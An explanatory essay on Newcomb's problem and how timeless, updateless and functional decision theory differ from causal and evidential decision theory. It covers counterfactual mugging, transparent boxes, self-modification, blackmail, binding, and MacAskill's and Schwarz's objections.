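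Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares policies with different probabilities of one-boxing. It calculates what each would earn from a predictor that responds to the policy, then adopts the best. With prizes of 10 and 1, it always takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the cut-off that (1 + *r*)/2 gives for those prizes. The agent was designed to guard against the worst case when it can't assign probabilities, but it doesn't use that ability here. Aryal and colleagues gave it the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It one-boxes because it lets the forecast vary with the policy it is scoring, and it would one-box without any gradual deliberation.

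## How do timeless, updateless and functional decision theory avoid the regress?

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory recommend one-boxing for reasons that the tickle defence doesn't undermine. In these theories, an agent chooses what its decision procedure will output. A good predictor has already worked out that output, so the agent treats the prediction as depending on it when comparing options.

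### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) builds on causal diagrams, which have a node for each fact and arrows from causes to effects. A CDT agent evaluates an act by setting the node for its physical act and following the arrows forward. No arrow leads from the act to the forecast, so the forecast stays fixed. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the computation that the agent is carrying out. One arrow runs from this node to the act and another to the forecast, because the predictor has modelled the same computation. The agent picks the result *a* with the highest value:

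Value(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* if this computation returns *a*) × U(*o*)

With a 99% accurate predictor, returning "one box" is worth $990,000 and returning "both boxes" is worth $11,000, the same as under EDT. But the two theories disagree about cases like Nozick's gene. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum and 99% of those who don't die of an abscess. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Choosing to chew gum is evidence of having the gene, but a TDT agent chews because no arrow runs from its computation to the gene and chewing lowers the risk with or without the gene.

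This lets one-boxers treat the forecast as varying with the choice while holding the gene fixed. The forecast varies because the predictor worked out what the agent's computation would return, but the gene would be there whatever the computation returned. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with reaching the same idea independently.

### Where the second-guessing stops

A second-guesser reasons that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the box is full and it should now take both. For a TDT agent, switching would be a different output of the same computation, so the agent has to evaluate it as "both boxes", which is worth $11,000. The predictor forecasts the final output of the agent's policy, even if that policy is to settle on one box and then switch.

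| Procedure | Final choice | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on one box and keep to it | One box | $990,000 |
| Settle on one box, then switch | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Settle on both boxes, then switch | One box | $990,000 |
| Settle on one box, switch, then switch back | One box | $990,000 |

The calculation still includes the $1,001,000 that the switcher hoped for, but its weight is only 0.01, the probability that the predictor mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer.

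A common objection is that an agent that has followed this argument will decide, on reflection, to take the thousand as well, since it is almost certain that it will take one box and about 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by separating what the agent believes from what it supposes when it weighs an option. The agent believes the box is full because its procedure returns "one box". To weigh two-boxing, it supposes that the procedure returns "both boxes", and under that supposition the box is probably empty.

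| Choice the agent expects to make | Belief that the box is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The CDT agent in the earlier programs also finished deliberating, but it valued both acts using its current belief about the box, so its only fixed point was two-boxing. Here the values don't depend on that belief, and the agent reaches its only fixed point, one-boxing, on the first pass.

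Two-boxers will say that this ignores dominance, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument assumes the act can change while the forecast stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If dominance is judged with the link between procedure and forecast kept in place, two-boxing does not dominate, so neither side can use dominance as a neutral test.

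### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong in 2009, when Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT in full. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent with source code *S* that receives an input *X* containing all its memories and sensory data. The agent chooses what *S* returns on input *X*. It treats the world as a program that calls *S*, or something logically equivalent to *S*, perhaps in several places. Newcomb's problem can be written in this form:

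```
world():
    forecast = predict(S, X)   # matches S(X) 99% of the time
    if forecast == "one box": opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                     opaque = 0
    if S(X) == "one box": return opaque
    else:                 return opaque + 1,000
```

The value of S(X) determines the agent's act and, 99% of the time, the forecast. The average payoffs are again $990,000 for "one box" and $11,000 for "both boxes".

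Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write Dai's rule, now known as UDT 1.0, as follows:

π\*(*o*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*u* given π\*(*o*) = *a*)

Here *o* is the agent's observation, π\*(*o*) is its response to *o*, and *u* is its utility. The agent calculates the expectation E with its prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything, which is why the theory is called updateless.

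An updateless agent can still use evidence, because it can respond differently to different observations. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and wants its predictions to score well on average. The best rule is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, just as ordinary updating does.

UDT's rule prevents the agent from swinging between choices, but it doesn't explain how the agent finds out what `predict(S, X)` returns. If the agent runs `predict`, the two programs may still call each other forever. Dai avoided this only by assuming that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which forms beliefs about the results of computations, and he called the handling of uncertainty about those results an open problem.

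### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it may have to guess what its other responses will be. Demski and colleagues give an example in which someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows the prizes throughout. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise.

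Suppose the agent treats its two presses as independent, and let *r* be the probability it assigns to the other press being red. Pressing red is then worth $5 × *r*, and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − *r*), so red looks better if *r* is above 2/3. An agent that starts out expecting red will press red both times and get $5, and its expectation will be correct. This is another stable choice that pays badly, although the agent is not second-guessing a predictor.

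The outcome depends on the prior. An agent that thought its two responses were closely linked would press green. It would also press green if nobody told it which attempt this was, because a single response would then determine both presses.

Dai fixed the problem in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses all of the agent's responses together:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E(*u* given π\* = π)

| First press | Second press | Prize |
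|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

UDT 1.1 compares the four rows and picks the first. It can't get stuck on red because it never has to predict its other response.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes choosing a policy as a calculation that the agent makes before it receives any input. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the response its policy assigns. If it remembers the policy, it has no more expected values to work out. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same thing whatever the opaque box contains, so it has only two policies to compare: one-boxing, with an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing, with an expected value of $11,000. UDT 1.0 and 1.1 therefore agree on one-boxing. A last-minute switch would require the agent to choose again after seeing the boxes, which UDT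 1.1 doesn't do.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that philosophers could compare directly with CDT and EDT. Their functional decision theory (FDT) selects an action by this rule:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*V* given do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *x* for its observation and *V* for the value of the outcome. *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including dependence on the results of computations. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets the value of one node and changes only the nodes that depend on it.

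The CDT version of the formula sets the agent's physical act instead. A CDT agent uses the observation to revise its beliefs about the world, while an FDT agent uses it to identify its choice as the output of its procedure on that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which makes it very similar to UDT 1.1, but they use single actions to keep the explanation simple.

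FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, but this doesn't bring back the regress, because the agent only needs a name for its output and can have one before it knows what the output is. A program can also contain an accurate description of itself, using the same technique as programs that print their own source code.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between a decision procedure and a forecast of its output *subjunctive dependence*. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are computing 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336 because their displays depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that match is only a correlation, since one could have been a different colour without the other being different too.

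Let *d* be how much the chance of a full box rises when the agent supposes that its procedure returns "one box" instead of "both boxes". FDT favours one-boxing when *d* is above 0.001. The tickle defence has the same cut-off, but there *d* measured evidence that introspection could remove. Under FDT, introspection doesn't lower *d*, because self-knowledge doesn't change whether the predictor modelled the agent's procedure. If the predictor relies only on age and schooling, *d* is about zero and FDT recommends taking both boxes, unless the people the statistics describe reason the way the agent does.

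FDT also settles on an answer in Death in Damascus. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If the man's decision procedure returns "flee", Death will be in Aleppo, and if it returns "stay", Death will be in Damascus. He dies either way, so he stays and saves $1,000. He would also pay $1 for a coin whose outcome Death could not predict. A CDT agent at the balance point would refuse to buy it, because it already acts as if it had an even chance of escape.

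### When the agent has already seen the outcome

In the standard problem, the agent learns nothing before acting that would make it regret its policy. In other problems it does, and the best policy then requires an act that looks like a pure loss. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the best-known example. Omega, who is honest and predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never play again.

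| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on the result of the toss compares only the payoffs for tails and refuses to pay, while UDT compares the average payoffs over heads and tails and pays. If Omega's forecast is equally accurate for either policy, paying is the better policy whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

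The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* says that CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay after the coin lands tails but would agree to the deal if asked beforehand. The wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined.

How much evidence an updateless agent acts on depends on what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues consider an agent that watches some practice tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. With Nesov's payoffs, it should pay if the estimated chance of tails is below 100/101 (about 99%). If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever the practice tosses showed.

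In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the box holds the million. The predictor puts it there only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing a full box. An agent who sees the million can take either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because it one-boxes when it can't see the money.

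There are four possible policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, their average winnings are:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

FDT and UDT 1.1 recommend the first policy, so the agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million. When an FDT agent considers two-boxing, it supposes that it responds to a full box by taking both boxes. If that were true, it would probably be looking at an empty box. An agent that felt a tickle whenever an opaque box was full would be in much the same position, and FDT would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor had forecast the agent's response to the tickle.

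The last policy in the table is to do the opposite of whatever the box reveals as the forecast. An agent with this policy seemed to make accurate prediction impossible when the predictor had to announce its forecast. Here the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to a full box. It can correctly forecast that the agent would take both boxes, and so leave the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

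Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people's intuitions about the transparent box are unreliable, because the same people often judge an equivalent case differently. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift only if she predicts that the person will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Many people think the rescued person should pay, even though refusing at that point would do them no harm. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is among those who hold that taking both transparent boxes is rational.

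### Would the agent want to rewrite itself?

A CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, so one might expect CDT agents that can rewrite themselves to become one-boxers.

Soares and Fallenstein show that self-modification works only in part. A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday will adopt whichever policy has the best effects from Monday onwards. It will take one box if the predictor examines it on Tuesday. But if the predictor examined it on Sunday, nothing it does on Monday can cause a different forecast, so it will still take both.

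They illustrate the danger with a blackmailer who has a copy of the agent's original code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the blackmailer decides, the agent can bind itself to refuse. A CDT agent may decline to do so, because it treats the stolen copy's decision as separate from its own. If the agent is sure that the copy would decline, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being bound. Choosing policies is therefore not enough to protect an agent that judges them only by what they cause. The agent must also recognise that the copy will decide as it does.

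Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call a policy self-modifying if it includes any action that rewrites the agent's other responses. Each such policy has an *effective policy* that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its own circuits and then behave as the rewired robot would have.

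The proof needs an assumption called policy fairness, which is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. A fair problem may punish an agent for walking east, but not for running on the wrong kind of processor. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense if the predictor responds only to what the agent will finally do. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy *m*, and let *e* be its effective policy.
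2. Since *e* involves no self-modification, the effective policy of *e* is *e* itself.
3. So *m* and *e* have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. The agent can therefore do just as well with *e* as with *m*, without modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one maximisation, which leaves no later decision for an earlier self to trust. They also consider UDT 1.1 unrealistic, because nobody could build a powerful agent by working out all its responses at once. With two actions and only 20 possible observations, there are 1,048,576 policies to compare. A real agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises.

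UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but Demski and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove a similar result for it. One version of the result assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. This assumption fails in the case of the red and green buttons, because two green presses are better than two red ones, but an agent that expects red sees a single green press as a mistake.

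In another version, the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 but not which actions it will choose. It must still estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move.

### What if the procedure had returned something else?

Each of these theories requires the agent to suppose that its procedure returns each option in turn. But a deterministic procedure returns only one result for a given input. If it returns "one box", then "it returns both boxes" is false as a matter of logic, like "6288 + 1048 = 3159". In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. To reach a sensible answer, the agent needs an account of *logical counterfactuals*, meaning what would be true if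 a given computation had a different result. Researchers have not agreed on one, and attempts to derive one from formal proofs have their own problems.

Drawing a graph by hand avoids the problem in simple cases, but Soares and Fallenstein explain why this is hard in general. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even after someone had disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies it 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and programs that never refer to it but whose results match its own. It is also unclear which things we can ask about in this way, for example whether it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a rock with "Low" written on it had "chosen" "High".

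Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone must supply the graph their formula uses, and they describe learning its dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends taking one box because the graph has an arrow from the procedure to the forecast, and it would recommend taking both if that arrow were removed. FDT therefore explains why someone who accepts the arrow should stop second-guessing, but it gives a two-boxer who rejects the arrow little reason to change their mind.

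Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the agent could avoid the impossible supposition by imagining that it used a different procedure, because the predictor modelled the procedure the agent actually has. The agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that procedure behaved like the other one, which raises the same question.

They are more optimistic about finding an answer, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. This is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't know whether an open conjecture is false, while an agent that has followed the argument for one-boxing is almost certain that its procedure does not return "both boxes".

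Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT faces the same difficulty, because a deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act yet has to imagine performing others. This is a fair reply to the objection that the idea of choosing an output is confused. But CDT has Pearl's worked-out method for learning what causes what, and nobody has an equivalent for logical dependence. For example, if a predictor relies on a rough psychological sketch of the agent, FDT recommends one-boxing when *d* is above 0.001, but there is no general method for working out *d*.

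## Why keep to the policy once the boxes are filled?

Both sides can agree that one-boxing is the more profitable policy for an agent to have when the predictor examines it. They disagree about whether the agent still has a reason to follow that policy once the boxes are filled, when nothing it does can remove the million.

### The case for taking the thousand

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version of the problem by Howard Sobel that makes the two-boxer's position vivid. On Monday a rich psychologist stops someone on the way to the bank and offers them a $1,000 bill. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 into the person's account if he predicted they would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted they would take it. He has tried this on 200 people, half of whom took the bill, and has been wrong only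 once. The balance is already fixed, and a friend at the bank who could see it would say to take the bill in either case.

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. Like Allan Gibbard and William Harper, he concludes that the predictor rewards irrationality, though he prefers to say "pre-reward", since the choice doesn't cause the payment.

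Lewis then considers whether one-boxers must accept this moral. They would have to if a predictor could reward expected irrationality by EDT's standard, as Newcomb's predictor does by CDT's. So he imagines a predictor who announces that he will fill the opaque box only for people he expects to choose irrationally according to EDT.

| Choice assumed to be irrational by EDT | Who finds the million | Choice that is then irrational by EDT |
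|---|---|---|
| One box | One-boxers | Both boxes |
| Both boxes | Two-boxers | One box |
| Neither | Nobody | One box |

Every row contains a contradiction, so the predictor cannot do what he has announced. Once he promises to reward a choice, that choice becomes rational for an EDT agent. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can say that their poverty proves nothing, and one-boxers can disagree, without either side being inconsistent.

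Lewis's proof concerns what the agent expects when it chooses. An EDT agent can still lose money predictably if it learns something first, as it does when both boxes are transparent. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) recounts another example, from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win.

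An EDT agent told that it will win prefers to win $2, so it bets on the Red Sox. If told that it will lose, it prefers to lose $1, so it again bets on the Red Sox. It can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, because the announcement has no effect on the games. It backs the Yankees and can expect to make $7. If ending up predictably poorer counts against a theory, it counts against EDT as well as CDT.

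### Binding in advance

If the predictor is 99% accurate, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction. If the agent misses that chance, it takes both boxes. These choices are consistent because binding itself beforehand would have affected what is in the opaque box, while taking only one box now would not.

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have an extra option that leads directly to the outcome of a plan, or it might have the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. Only the extra option helps an agent that follows CDT. If it used willpower to carry out a plan to take one box when it could also take the thousand, it would no longer be following CDT.

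Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used the extra option to defend standard decision theory in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time at ever shorter intervals. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she always gains by accepting the next one. She accepts them all and ends up with −9, though refusing every piece would have left her with 0. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself to stopping, not the theory that guides her choices.

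Meacham thinks this excuse is too generous. He discusses a version of Death in Damascus in which a man who follows CDT is in the desert, an hour from each city, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He walks towards Aleppo until he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, then turns towards Damascus until the same thing happens. He can foresee that he will spend four extra hours walking back and forth, hungry and thirsty, but he does it anyway. He would avoid this if he could bind himself to one city.

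To Meacham, saying that the man would be fine if he could bind himself just means that he would be fine in a different situation. Knowing everything would help him too, but a theory has to guide people who don't know everything. This defense of the theory would work if every theory led agents who can't bind themselves into the same trouble, but Meacham argues that some don't. In Newcomb's problem, binding doesn't help a CDT agent if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born.

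### Following the policy without being bound

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier gave an early argument for following the best policy without external constraint. McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises Gauthier's conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility in each choice. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who have it, because this brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with people. Second, it is rational to act on that disposition once one has it. Gauthier called a person with this disposition a constrained maximiser, and accepted that such a person should take $1,000,000 over $1,001,000 when both boxes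 are transparent.

In McClennen's own theory of resolute choice, a resolute agent adopts the plan with the best prospects and later carries it out because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. This helps an agent that considered Newcomb's problem before the forecast and planned to take one box. It gives less guidance to someone who first hears of the problem after the boxes are filled.

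Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" doesn't require an earlier plan. It tells the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. The agent considers strategies that assign an act to every decision problem it could face, and scores each one by:

CoEU(strategy) = sum over possible worlds *w* of P₀(*w*, given or caused by the strategy) × U₀(*w*)

P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial beliefs and values. The theory is evidential if it uses "given" and causal if it uses "caused by". The evidential version takes one box, even if both are transparent. The causal version takes both if the predictor made the forecast before the agent existed, since the agent's strategy could not have caused the forecast. Meacham's theory is very close to UDT 1.1, except that it has no account of computations.

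Some readers asked Meacham why an agent should rely on its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. He answers that the agent still uses what it has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. The initial beliefs only determine which strategy is best. Anyone who objects that rational acts maximise expected utility by current beliefs has assumed the standard theory. Meacham admits that his theory has some odd results. For example, it implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should go there and not drink, even if she believes that once there she will probably drink.

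Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". He separates the decision from the act and suggests that the decision is the common cause of the forecast and the act. It leads the predictor to fill the box, and later leads the agent to take only that box. The tickle defence had instead assumed a hidden factor that influenced both the forecast and the decision. On Spohn's account, the agent can follow CDT and decide on one box because of what that decision causes.

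Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention. The money doesn't depend on drinking, so by noon there seems to be no reason to drink, and someone who foresees this can't form the intention. Spohn answers that a real decision includes refusing to reconsider it. The person decides before midnight, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, and drinks at noon without reopening the question.

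In Newcomb's problem, however, people may first hear about the game when they are standing in front of the boxes. Spohn proposes that a rational person was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people have a settled view on whether there are polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A two-boxer can also ask what someone should do if they reconsider in front of the boxes. Spohn defines a decision as something one doesn't reconsider, which rules out the question without answering it.

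Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory also relies on causal links, but it treats predictors and simulations as responding to the agent's policy. Barnett presents it as a candidate for AI systems, which are more likely than people to have copies and to have others read their code. Like an updateless agent, Barnett's agent ignores certain observations. Barnett argues that this is useful when an agent needs to give others reliable assurances, since an agent that reconsiders after every observation may break its word once it has been paid.

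### Do FDT agents do better?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). In one of his cases, a victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar position again. FDT recommends refusing, because someone who would refuse is unlikely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the victim has already been blackmailed. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

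Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent have both already received the threat, the CDT agent does better. The FDT agent's advantage is that it receives fewer threats. A reader replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent can never receive a threat, so the situation that favours CDT is impossible. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer can make mistakes. He prefers to compare theories across decision problems regardless of how the agents came to face them, though he says he can't prove this is the better test.

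Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma. Schwarz points out that a two-boxer can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. The restriction does rule out one of his other examples, in which someone gives agents worse options simply because they use FDT.

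In Schwarz's own counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case.

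The case resembles the transparent Newcomb problem, with existence in place of the million and a happier life in place of the thousand. An FDT agent does better only if the comparison includes people who would never have existed. Someone comfortable leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box could accept that comparison, but the case is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants than how it decides. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. These changes don't make the agent one-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz considers the problem too rare to matter.

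### The bomb

William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, bases his main objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle, and he gives a case in which FDT violates it.

The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

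CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, for the reason that appears when the policies are compared from before the prediction. Suppose that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb:

| Response to seeing the bomb | Chance of facing the bomb | Result if the agent faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 in 10²⁴ | Burns to death |
| Take Right | Almost 1 | Pays $100 |

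Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than about $10²⁶ to avoid that death. This threshold depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. With a failure rate of 1%, FDT would recommend Right to anyone who valued avoiding the death at more than about $10,000. MacAskill's case therefore needs an almost perfect predictor and an agent who faces one of its extremely rare errors.

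In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski defends taking Left. He argues that policies should be judged by the probabilities used to set up the problem. MacAskill's description includes a failure rate, so it allows for other outcomes in which the agent finds no bomb. Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify a definite procedure for getting agents into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do under that procedure.

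MacAskill had objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but after tasting both, prefers hummus. Judging by the earlier beliefs seems to favour avocado. Demski replies that it favours the policy of eating whichever filling one turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't resolve the bomb case, where the policy that was best beforehand requires an act that the agent knows will kill it.

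Another commenter pointed out that FDT's answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, and the predictor would normally have left the box empty. An agent that sees a bomb would then know the predictor had made a mistake. It could take Right without having affected the prediction, so an updateless agent would pay the $100. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, an agent that sees one can't be sure it isn't the simulation. A purely selfish agent would still take Right, because only a real agent can burn for its choice. The commenter thinks people may have such values, and notes that UDT can't represent them because its values apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark any individual as "me". Someone else replied that even this selfish agent would want to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes.

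A CDT agent that could bind itself before the predictor ran the simulation would also choose Left, saving $100 at a risk of 10⁻²⁴. CDT and FDT therefore agree on the best policy here but disagree about what an unbound agent should do when it sees the bomb.

### Which forecasts depend on the agent's procedure?

FDT takes both boxes when the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's procedure, and MacAskill argues that this is true of most Newcomb problems. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of FDT's appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

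MacAskill raises a related problem about borderline cases. Suppose a brain lesion makes people take one box and also, by a mindless process, causes money to appear in it. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead runs through an agent who inspects the lesion and forecasts the choice, FDT seems to recommend taking one box. MacAskill thinks it implausible that a tiny change between these cases could reverse the right answer. Yet an EDT agent also switches abruptly when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. A sudden switch is a problem for FDT only if the dependence behind it is also all or nothing, and FDT has no settled account of that dependence.

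MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one would omit it, and vice versa. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different things if it means "negative". Similarly, whether the predictor ran the agent's procedure may depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's states, and FDT's recommendation would then depend on that choice too. Demski answers that other theories also have trouble with agents that are physical programs. EDT, for example, runs into difficulty when an agent can prove too much about its own actions. That may be true, but CDT's recommendation to two-box does not depend on what the predictor computed.

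### A good disposition and a rational act

Much of this dispute confuses the question of which disposition is best to have with the question of which act is rational now. MacAskill proposes answering both with what he calls global CDT, which evaluates dispositions, rules and acts separately by their effects. On this view, it may be right to be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, if others can detect that disposition, and still be right to defect in a particular one. In Newcomb's problem, a person with the best disposition will act irrationally when choosing between the options, and MacAskill sees no contradiction in that.

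He adds that the best disposition depends on the world one lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything else. He also says the best procedure for a real person would not look much like CDT, EDT or FDT, because nobody could do the calculations all the time.

Gauthier's second step is to deny that the two questions can have different answers. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* attributes the same position to one-boxers who ask which decision theory would lead to the greatest payoff and use the answer to decide which act is rational. The post recommends Derek Parfit's arguments against Gauthier. The toxin puzzle also shows why the step needs defending. In the puzzle, intending to drink the toxin earns $10,000, but drinking it brings only sickness, so a good reason for having the intention is not automatically a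 reason to drink.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher revises Gauthier's view and concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer his version to CDT. He argues instead that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. If those purposes include deciding whom to trust or what habits to teach, dispositions matter more than single acts. A two-boxer can reply that people also use the idea to decide what to do next, with the boxes in front of them.

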